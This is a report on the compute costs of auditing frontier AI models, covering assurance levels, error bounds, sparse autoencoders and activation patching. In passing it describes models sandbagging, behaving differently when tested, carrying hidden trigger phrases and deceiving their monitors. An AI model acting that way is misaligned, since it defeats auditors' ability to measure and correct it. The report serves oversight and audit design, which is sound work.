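# What Model Audits Cost in Compute, and Which Guarantees Survive Cheaper Methods

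## What does a model audit measure, and how is its compute counted?

An AI model audit is an examination of a model by people outside the company that built it, done so that others, such as regulators or customers, can decide how far to rely on the model. The most capable models today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A developer sets the weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text. The network makes trillions of these predictions, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the next batch slightly better. Nobody designs the resulting behaviour line by line or can work it out by reading the weights, so auditors have to measure it. Measurement takes computing power ("compute"), in some cases more than training took, so auditors use approximations.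 These save compute by giving something up, often the property that made the measurement trustworthy.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what mature auditing would look like. They define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the state of the art, and they want auditors with access to non-public information to check both developers' safety claims and how developers behave. The audits they propose would cover whole companies, including security, hardware and internal decision-making. Measuring the model is only one part of such an audit, but it is the part where too little compute can change the result.

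### Four ways to measure a model

In mechanistic analysis, the auditor asks which computations inside the model produce a given behaviour. In weight-space sampling, the auditor draws random weight settings close to the trained ones, favouring those that fit the training data well, and asks how many nearby versions of the model would have done about as well. Influence estimation estimates which training examples a particular output depends on. Capability evaluation tests what the model can do by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a test computer.

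Each audit measurement has an exact form with known theoretical properties and a less compute-intensive form that people actually use. Influence estimation is the clearest example. To measure exactly what one document contributed to a model, an auditor would retrain the model without that document and compare the two models, which takes a full training run for each document. The less compute-intensive form uses the finished model to estimate this difference without retraining.

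### When a number is good enough to act on

A measurement is audit-grade if its error is known, or bounded, well enough for an outsider to rely on it in a decision. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and an auditor measures 12%. If the error is at most 3 percentage points, the developer has met the condition. If the error could be 15 points, the auditor can't tell whether the true rate is above 20%. Even a 3-point error would be too large if the auditor had measured 19%. No method is therefore audit-grade in itself, because the acceptable error depends on the decision and the measured value. A measurement with an error of unknown size is worse than one with a known large error, because readers can't tell whether it is accurate enough to rely on.

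Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust from the company. Their cost estimates, which they offer "with very high uncertainty", cover the whole engagement, not just compute.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What can still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
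| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, samples of training logs, some training data, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that subverts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
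| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

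Capability evaluation starts at the lowest level. At AAL-2, auditors begin using the model's internals to check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. AAL-3 calls for comprehensive research into how the model works. Brundage and colleagues do not list weight-space sampling or influence estimation at any level, although AAL-3 gives auditors the access both methods require (weights, gradients, training data).

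The levels mostly rank how hard it would be for a company to fool its auditor, not whether the auditor's method gives the right answer. A team with AAL-4 access could establish beyond reasonable doubt that it had tested the right model on untampered hardware, and still report an estimate that is biased or whose error nobody can state.

### The kinds of guarantee

From here on, "guarantee" means a property that a method provably has under stated assumptions. The example of an opinion poll illustrates why different kinds of guarantee have to be distinguished.

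In a large city, 52% of voters favour a new bridge. A pollster who telephones 100 of them at random will usually get a result between 42% and 62%, which is a noisy estimate. If she calls 10,000, her result will usually fall between 51% and 53%. A second pollster calls only landlines during working hours, so he reaches mostly retired people, of whom 45% favour the bridge. With 10,000 calls, he gets between 44% and 46% nearly every time. Making more calls reduces the noise in the first pollster's estimate, but it doesn't correct the second pollster's error and makes him more confident in his wrong result.

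The first pollster's method is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions her results average out to the truth. This matters to anyone with a budget because, with an unbiased method, you can usually work out how many calls a given accuracy requires. Her error shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many calls.

Consistency allows a method to be biased at any finite budget, but requires its error to vanish as compute grows without limit. Suppose the landline pollster adds mobile numbers as his funding rises, until his list covers every voter and he calls them all. Each poll before the last is biased, but the last one gives the true result. Since every real budget is limited, an auditor also needs to know how large the error could be at a particular budget, which consistency alone doesn't establish. A finite error bound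 does, by proving that the error at the compute used is at most a stated amount, with a stated probability. The official deciding about the 20% threshold needs this kind of guarantee.

When an auditor sees no harmful answers, they can still estimate an upper bound on how often the model gives them. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 3,000 clean answers, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. Getting below one in a million takes about three million clean answers. The bound applies only to the kinds of prompts the auditor sampled. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 audit conclusion, a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion does not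 come with a bound unless the auditors can also state how many independent attempts they made and how they chose them.

All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The last kind of guarantee is that the audit's result holds even if the model behaves differently when tested. In the poll, if voters recognise the pollster's number and lie, the forecast will be wrong even if the sample is random and the error bound is correct for the answers people gave. The auditor cannot measure this bias from test results, however many they collect, so evidence has to come from somewhere else, for example from inside the model. Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance to become more likely as systems become more capable.

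### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a token passes through the model (a forward pass), each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes gradients, or how much the prediction error would change if each parameter moved slightly. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One computes the gradients for the parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4 FLOP, bringing the total for training to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

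The rule counts only active parameters, the weights a model uses to process a given token. In many large models, these are a fraction of the total. The rule also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the rule undercounts for very long documents.

One illustrative reference model will serve for every cost example. It has 400 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens:

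6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP.

Operations can be converted into money using the price of an hour on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. If the chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak in the number format common in training, an H100-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. The training run then takes about 69 million H100-hours, or 50,000 chips running for 58 days, and costs about $174 million at $2.50 per H100-hour.

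The same arithmetic applies to audits. Running a million tokens forward through the reference model costs $1.39, and running them forward and backward costs $4.17. Three million answers of 1,000 tokens each, enough for the one-in-a-million bound above, cost about $4,200. This is a minimum, because a model uses the chip less efficiently when writing an answer one token at a time than when reading finished text. Even so, a useful guarantee about short answers can cost a few thousand dollars, while computing the exact influence of a single training document costs $174 million.

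### The price of an hour, and the size of the model

An hourly rate of $2.50 is slightly below H100 rental prices in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median of 36 advertised rates at $3.53. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first gives more weight to large deals and the second reflects asking prices. By 28 November the implied rental price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* shows lower prices for one-year H100 contracts, which rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

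| H100 price | Per hour | Training the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| Price in all examples | $2.50 | $174 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Implied price, November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $205 million |
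| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million |

Dollar costs are proportional to the price, so a reader who prefers the November figure can add 18% to every dollar amount. The price doesn't affect comparisons between methods, since a measurement that takes 1% of the training compute does so at any price, so this report uses $2.50 throughout. Newer chips do not obviously lower the cost. In the same November reading, Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 an hour, and at that price it has to do 3.2 times the useful work of an H100 to break even.

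The size of the reference model needs its own justification because developers rarely publish training compute. Anthropic recently published some of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training refine it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

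This puts the reference model at the upper end of the range for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though it may well be smaller than the company's largest model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that the range covers only "most" releases, so the top models could have used more. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. That fits the reference model well, but Nesov inferred it from prices and hardware, and had previously guessed 650 billion.

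Training compute determines roughly how much compute an audit needs, but it is a poor guide to what the auditor will find. In an example Radar Digital gives from the same disclosure, three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, so an outsider who knew only the size of the pretraining run would have missed it.

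### What the bill leaves out

An audit requires more than compute. It needs specialists to design the tests and interpret the results, and there are few of them. Access also costs money, because a developer that opens its weights to outsiders needs secure facilities and legal agreements. Audits take time as well, and the developer may change the model before the auditors have finished. The dollar figures in the cost examples cover only compute.

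Compute should be considered separately from an audit's other costs. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but they add that rising stakes may justify using more compute, which could cancel the saving. By their estimates, spending the entire $1 million of a basic AAL-2 engagement on H100s, with nothing left for staff, would buy 400,000 H100-hours, only about 0.6% of the reference model's training run. That is enough to run the model forward and backward once over 240 billion of its 40 trillion training tokens.

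## What does it cost to break a frontier model's activations into features?

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a text into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Suppose the reference model has 100 layers and its lists have 16,384 entries. For mechanistic analysis, the auditor first has to find out what these numbers represent. Looking at one entry at a time rarely helps, because the same entry tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than a list has entries, so each concept is a pattern across many entries (a direction), and the patterns overlap.

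A model's features are the directions in its activations that it actually uses. Researchers separate them by training a sparse autoencoder, a second and much shallower network. The autoencoder produces a dictionary of latents, each of which should ideally match one feature.

### From activations to latents

The auditor runs the model over a large sample of text and records the activations *x* at one layer, a list of *d* numbers for each token. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix with *n* rows, which gives each of the *n* latents a score. In the design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the autoencoder then keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the surviving latents, each multiplied by its score:

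*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*)), and x̂ = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

Here *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared reconstruction error:

*L* = ‖*x* − x̂‖²

Each matrix has *d* × *n* entries, so the dictionary has about 2*dn* parameters.

The limit on *k* makes the result readable. If the model is processing a court report and *k* is 32, the autoencoder has to describe the model's state with 32 latents out of millions, perhaps one for courtrooms and one for the past tense. A person can check 32 labelled latents. Older designs kept every latent with a positive score and penalised the sum of the scores, but that penalty also shrinks scores that should be large. Another design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of latents whose scores exceed it.

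A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from the block's input, rather than to reconstruct that input. This makes it more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

### The bill for the reference model

Suppose each layer's dictionary has 16 million latents, as many as the largest one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4's activations, and is trained on 10 billion tokens of text. Each dictionary then has 2 × 16,384 × 16 million, or about 524 billion, parameters, which is more than the 400 billion active parameters of the model being analyzed.

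| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP | $14,000 |
| Training one layer's dictionary, dense arithmetic | 6 × (5.24 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | $55,000 |
| Training dictionaries for 100 layers | 100 times the line above | $5.5 million |
| The same with sparse kernels, at best | one sixth of the line above | $910,000 |
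| Storage for one layer | 10^10 × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes | 330 TB |

One forward pass yields the activations of every layer, so the auditor pays the $14,000 only once. Dictionaries for all 100 layers cost only about 3% as much as the training run, but that is still more than five times the $1 million starting price of the AAL-2 engagements that Brundage and colleagues describe.

Sparse kernels, which are chip programs that skip multiplications by zero, reduce the compute needed without making the answer less accurate. A dense training step consists of six matrix multiplications of equal size. Only the encoder's forward pass has to use all 16 million latents, because it must compute every score to find the highest ones. The other five multiplications involve just the few active latents, so Gao and colleagues put the maximum saving at a factor of six. However, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues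 (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that JumpReLU's training signal also reaches inactive latents, so skipping them changes the result, although they think the change may be unimportant.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. For the reference model, the comparison depends on how many layers the auditor keeps. Generating the activations again costs $14,000 regardless of the number of layers, which is $42 per terabyte for one layer and $0.42 per terabyte for all 100. Storing all 100 layers may well cost more than running the model again.

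This estimate also excludes the cost of labeling the latents, because training produces only unlabeled directions. If the reference model writes the labels and reads 5,000 tokens of example text for each latent, labeling one layer takes 80 billion tokens and costs $111,000, twice as much as training the dictionary.

It also excludes failed attempts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), most single-layer transcoders took about three hours each to train on one H200 chip, but all the runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, took about 300 hours. At $55,000 per run, trying 100 settings would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate on small dictionaries and extrapolated to the large ones.

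### How many latents, and how much text?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls predictably as dictionaries grow. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. Since the compute per token is proportional to *n*, doubling the latents multiplied the total compute by about three. They also fitted a formula for the final error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. For 16 million latents with *k* = 32, the formula gives about 0.30. Of this, 0.20 would remain no matter how many latents were added, and doubling the dictionary would reduce the error by only about 0.01. These figures are extrapolations, because they ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent dictionary finished training and left it out of the fit. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries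 to reach the same error.

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (November 2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov separated the number of unique activations in the training set from the total number of presentations, which counts repeats. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. With 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion presentations, replaying 20 million unique activations 64 times came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. Autoencoders with 128,000 latents needed 160 million unique activations. Across the experiments, replay cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in explained variance.

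At the largest training budget, the required buffer grew in proportion to the dictionary, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. If that ratio held for 16 million latents, more than a hundred times the largest size tested, the dictionary would need about 20 billion unique activations. The 10 billion tokens in the cost estimate would then be too few, and replay would save nothing. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest dictionary. Using that many tokens on the reference model raises the dense cost to $218,000 per layer, or $22 million for 100 layers.

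Replay can also miss rare features without noticeably lowering explained variance, because they barely affect the average. If a feature occurs in a fraction *p* of tokens, a buffer of *U* independent activations has a (1 − *p*)^*U* chance of missing it completely. A buffer of 20 million activations would miss a feature that occurs once in 20 million tokens 37% of the time, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost never miss it. Koriagin and colleagues use the same formula to explain why replay can't introduce an absent feature, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee what sample size is enough, because real activations are correlated. An auditor searching for a hidden trigger should be reluctant to use replay to save compute.

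### What Google and Anthropic have trained

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two small Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so producing the autoencoders would cost at least $110,000 at the reference price. The stored activations took up about 22 petabytes.

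Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over one trillion parameters. Just two of the dictionaries in the reference bill would together have that many parameters.

Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through many layers then doesn't appear as a new feature in each. But each feature needs separate decoder weights for every layer it contributes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the compute if the arithmetic is dense. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that with sparse kernels, compute grows roughly linearly, but they trained full cross-layer transcoders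 only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Breaking a small model's activations into features takes a modest amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two Gemma 2 models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for this kind of training, reports a measured time for a Llama model.

| Cross-layer transcoder | Size | Compute | At the reference price |
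|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Ameisen and colleagues, estimate) | 2 million features, 1 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP | $660 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Ameisen and colleagues, estimate) | 5 million features, 3 billion tokens | 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP | $12,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (*CLT-Forge*, measured) | 65,536 features per layer, 307 million tokens | 141 H100-hours | $350 |

At frontier scale, the number of features determines whether the method is affordable. A cross-layer transcoder with 16 million features in each of the reference model's 100 layers would cost about $141 million with dense arithmetic, or 81% of the cost of the original training run. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 commercial model, had 30 million features in total across all layers. A transcoder with that many features for the reference model, trained on 10 billion tokens, would cost about $2.6 million.

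### When does an autoencoder find the true features?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised case in which the true features are known and the activations are a weighted sum of them. One example stores three features in two numbers. Feature A alone sets the first number, while B raises the second and C lowers it. If the strengths of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are 0.5 and 0.2.

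An autoencoder with the lowest achievable error on such data assigns 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B and zero to C. The strongest feature now looks weaker than A, and C appears inactive although it was strongly active. These values misrepresent the model's state even though the decoder reconstructs the activations from them with zero error.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. The autoencoder then recovers every feature. If it also has exactly as many latents as there are true features, the solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

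The guarantee holds under its assumption, but that assumption looks far from the conditions in a language model. Ameisen and colleagues work with about a hundred active features per token. When features overlap, more training data won't help, because the method converges on the wrong answer. An auditor needs a bound on the error in the features, and measuring the reconstruction error, however precisely, doesn't give her one.

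### What the dictionary leaves out

Real dictionaries don't reach zero reconstruction error either. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. For the reference model, which cost $174 million to train, that would mean predictions as poor as those from a $17 million training run. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from removing the layer's activations entirely. Removing them is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

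More latents and data would close only part of the gap. With 32 active latents per token, the curve that Koriagin and colleagues fitted levels off at an explained variance of 0.76, so even an unlimited dictionary would miss about a quarter of the variation. Allowing more active latents lowers the error but gives the auditor more to interpret.

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 latents on numerical summaries of scientific abstracts. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one and found that broad topics in the smaller dictionaries split into narrower ones in the larger. These dictionaries were tiny and the data was easier, but the paper cites earlier work that found the same splitting in commercial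 language models. So the number of "deception features" an audit reports depends partly on how many latents the auditor chose to train.

A related fault is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers. A latent for weapons might fire on "sword" and "grenade" but not on "rifle", because "rifle" has its own latent. Anyone using the weapons latent as an alarm would miss the rifles. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google modified the training loss to reduce absorption. More varied data doesn't reliably help. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, absorption got worse with larger buffers for two of the three dictionary sizes.

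The latents a dictionary learns also depend on chance, because training begins from random weights and, outside the extremely sparse case, the theory doesn't guarantee that two runs will end with the same ones. Earlier work that O'Neill and colleagues cite found that some latents do recur between independently trained dictionaries. To learn how many of her own latents recur, an auditor has to train at least one more dictionary from a different random seed, at another $55,000 per layer. McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for some of their dictionaries, so others can make the comparison on Gemma 3 without that expense. Koriagin and colleagues trained each configuration in their main grid only once, so those results have no error bars for variation between seeds.

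A cross-layer transcoder might also compute its answers differently from the model, even if it has no error on its training data, as Ameisen and colleagues warn. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties favoured this replacement.

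### Could a simpler method do the job?

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for can use a linear probe, which is much cheaper. A linear probe is a single direction, fitted to separate labelled examples of a concept from examples without it. Running 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each through the reference model costs $14, and fitting the probe adds almost nothing. On compute alone, one layer's dictionary costs as much as about 3,900 probes.

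There is little evidence that dictionaries beat probes at this job. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, and the best single latent did better than the best single entry in the activation list. That is a weak baseline, because an ordinary probe can combine all the entries. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed poor performance on classification and steering (changing behaviour by adjusting features) among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. Six months later, McDougall and colleagues still listed the comparison with simple baselines as an open problem, and said they had become less excited about research into new autoencoder designs.

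Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares dictionaries with the model's own feed-forward units, which need no extra training, and finds the units nearly as interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

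The best defence of dictionaries is that classification is the wrong test for them. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts somebody has thought of, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels. Gao and colleagues traced a prompt's likely outputs back through a dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Forcing the profanity latent to negative values made the model swear much less. Ameisen and colleagues add that the training compute is spent once and spread over every later investigation. They also report that their case studies found mechanisms for planning and refusal, which they partly confirmed by intervening on the model.

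This is a good argument for using dictionaries to generate leads. An auditor can test a feature she has found by changing it and seeing what the model does. The argument is much less help when the search finds nothing.

### Why a missing feature doesn't mean a missing concept

An auditor who searches 16 million labelled latents for anything related to a secret trigger phrase may find no match because the phrase never occurred in her sample. If the phrase appears on average once per 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, there is a 37% chance that a 10-billion-token sample doesn't contain it.

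A trigger phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 100 times during training, but could still end up without a latent. Gao and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and then train it to reconstruct the remaining error. They do this because up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. But a latent for the trigger phrase would count as dead for most of the training run, and the extra training might well make it represent something else.

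The model may also represent the concept in a part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or at a layer the auditor didn't cover. McDougall and colleagues note that dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and ask how to measure how much is missing. A latent for the concept may also exist but have a misleading label. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an automated scoring method gives a high score to the explanation that it fires on every "stop". Checking a whole dictionary for that kind of error required too much compute, so they used a less demanding method that recognises only simple word patterns.

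An auditor who samples 3,000 answers and finds them all harmless can put an upper limit on how often the model gives harmful ones. She can't calculate a similar limit after searching 16 million latents and finding nothing, because nobody knows how often a dictionary has a latent for a concept that the model has. She could estimate that rate by training models to hold known secrets and counting how many show up as latents. She would need a new dictionary for each model, or at least a retrained one, and the estimate would apply to secrets similar to those she planted.

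## What does it cost to find the mechanism behind a behaviour, and can the finding be proved?

An auditor who finds a latent labelled "deception" knows that a pattern in the activations tends to accompany deceptive text, but not whether the model uses that pattern to produce the text. To find out, she has to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output. Each experiment is exact and costs a fraction of a cent, but a frontier model has so many parts that testing them all can cost more than training the model did.

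### Swapping one activation

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair in which the model has to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. The auditor runs the model on the Beijing prompt and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Barcelona prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved value. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the answer depends on what that component computed.

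effect(*n*) = *M*(Barcelona prompt, with component *n* set to its Beijing value) − *M*(Barcelona prompt)

Here *M* is any number calculated from the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain". A component can be as large as a layer or as small as one neuron at one token. A common choice is the attention head, one of the units that carry out a layer's attention step.

The result gives the effect of that swap on that pair of prompts, by that measure, with no estimation error. Anyone with the weights can reproduce it up to rounding. But it covers only that case, and the same component might have a different effect if Lisbon replaced Beijing.

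On a 1,000-token prompt, one forward pass through the reference model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP and costs about $0.0014. Each component needs its own pass. Suppose the model has 100 attention heads in each of its 100 layers, and 65,536 neurons in each feed-forward block.

| What the auditor patches, one at a time | Forward passes | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each head, at all positions together | 10,000 | $14 |
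| Each head at each position | 10 million | $14,000 |
| Each neuron at each position | 6.6 billion | $9.1 million |

The last row is realistic, because Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. A patch affects only later layers and the same or later tokens, so an auditor who reuses the rest of the run could cut these costs to about a quarter. But one pair of prompts is rarely enough to support a conclusion, and measuring every neuron on 100 pairs would still cost about $230 million, more than the training run.

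### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, a shortcut that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in 2022, replaces all those runs with one calculation. Write *a* for a component's activation on the Barcelona prompt and *a* + *δ* for its value on the Beijing prompt. A Taylor expansion splits the exact effect into parts:

*M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + higher-order terms

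The gradient ∇*M*(*a*) is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in the activation, and the Hessian *H* describes how that rate changes. Attribution patching keeps the gradient term and drops the rest. If a neuron's activation goes from 2.0 to 3.5 and its gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the auditor needs a forward pass on each prompt, to get the values of *δ*, and one backward pass on the Barcelona prompt. For the reference model, this costs about 0.6 cents for all 6.6 billion neuron positions.

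The estimate works well when the output changes almost linearly with the activation, but attention often doesn't behave that way. Each head scores the earlier tokens, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), where *s* is its score minus the other's. Suppose *s* is 8 on the Barcelona prompt and the swap changes it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, so the head now reads mostly from the other token. But at *s* = 8 the curve is almost flat (the softmax is "saturated"), with a slope of 0.00034. Multiplying that slope by the drop of 10 in *s* gives an estimated fall of 0.0034, which is about 260 times too small. This head could matter most to the answer and still rank near the bottom of the auditor's list.

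Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in Pythia-12B, an open research model, and identified another cause of missed components. A component's indirect effect on the output, through later layers, can oppose its direct effect. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the true total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% reduces the estimated total to almost zero.

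Missed components are a bigger problem than false alarms. An auditor discovers a false alarm when she patches the component and sees no effect, but she never patches a component whose estimated effect is near zero.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on what the auditor is patching. For neurons and heads in models of up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried. But for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report in *RelP* that its estimates had a correlation of only 0.006 with the exact effects, which made them practically worthless. When they replaced the gradients with propagation rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older explanation method, the correlation rose to 0.956 with the same number of passes. Nothing guarantees a similar result on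 another model, and the only way to check is to run some exact patches.

### Correcting the estimate and bounding what it misses

Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for each of the two failures. For the activations that determine a head's attention scores, they recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. In the example above, the auditor would then start from the true change in weight, 0.88. This adds less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect. On the reference model, 100 extra backward passes cost 28 cents. The extra passes help less when the auditor averages over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to be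 specific to one prompt.

The auditor then patches the 1,024 highest-ranked components exactly, which costs $1.42. For the remainder, Kramár and colleagues offer a diagnostic that bounds how large a missed effect could be. In each run, the auditor overwrites a random group of the remaining components all at once. Each component is in some groups and not others, so after many runs she can compare the average effect with and without it. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the effect of any remaining component, at a confidence level such as 99%. Each run provides evidence about every remaining component and takes one forward pass, so 10,000 runs cost $14. How tight a limit those runs give depends on how much the group effects vary.

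This is an error bound, but it holds only if the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects and the measurements are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that the second condition tended to hold. The first is an assumption about how the model works, and it fails wherever components interact strongly.

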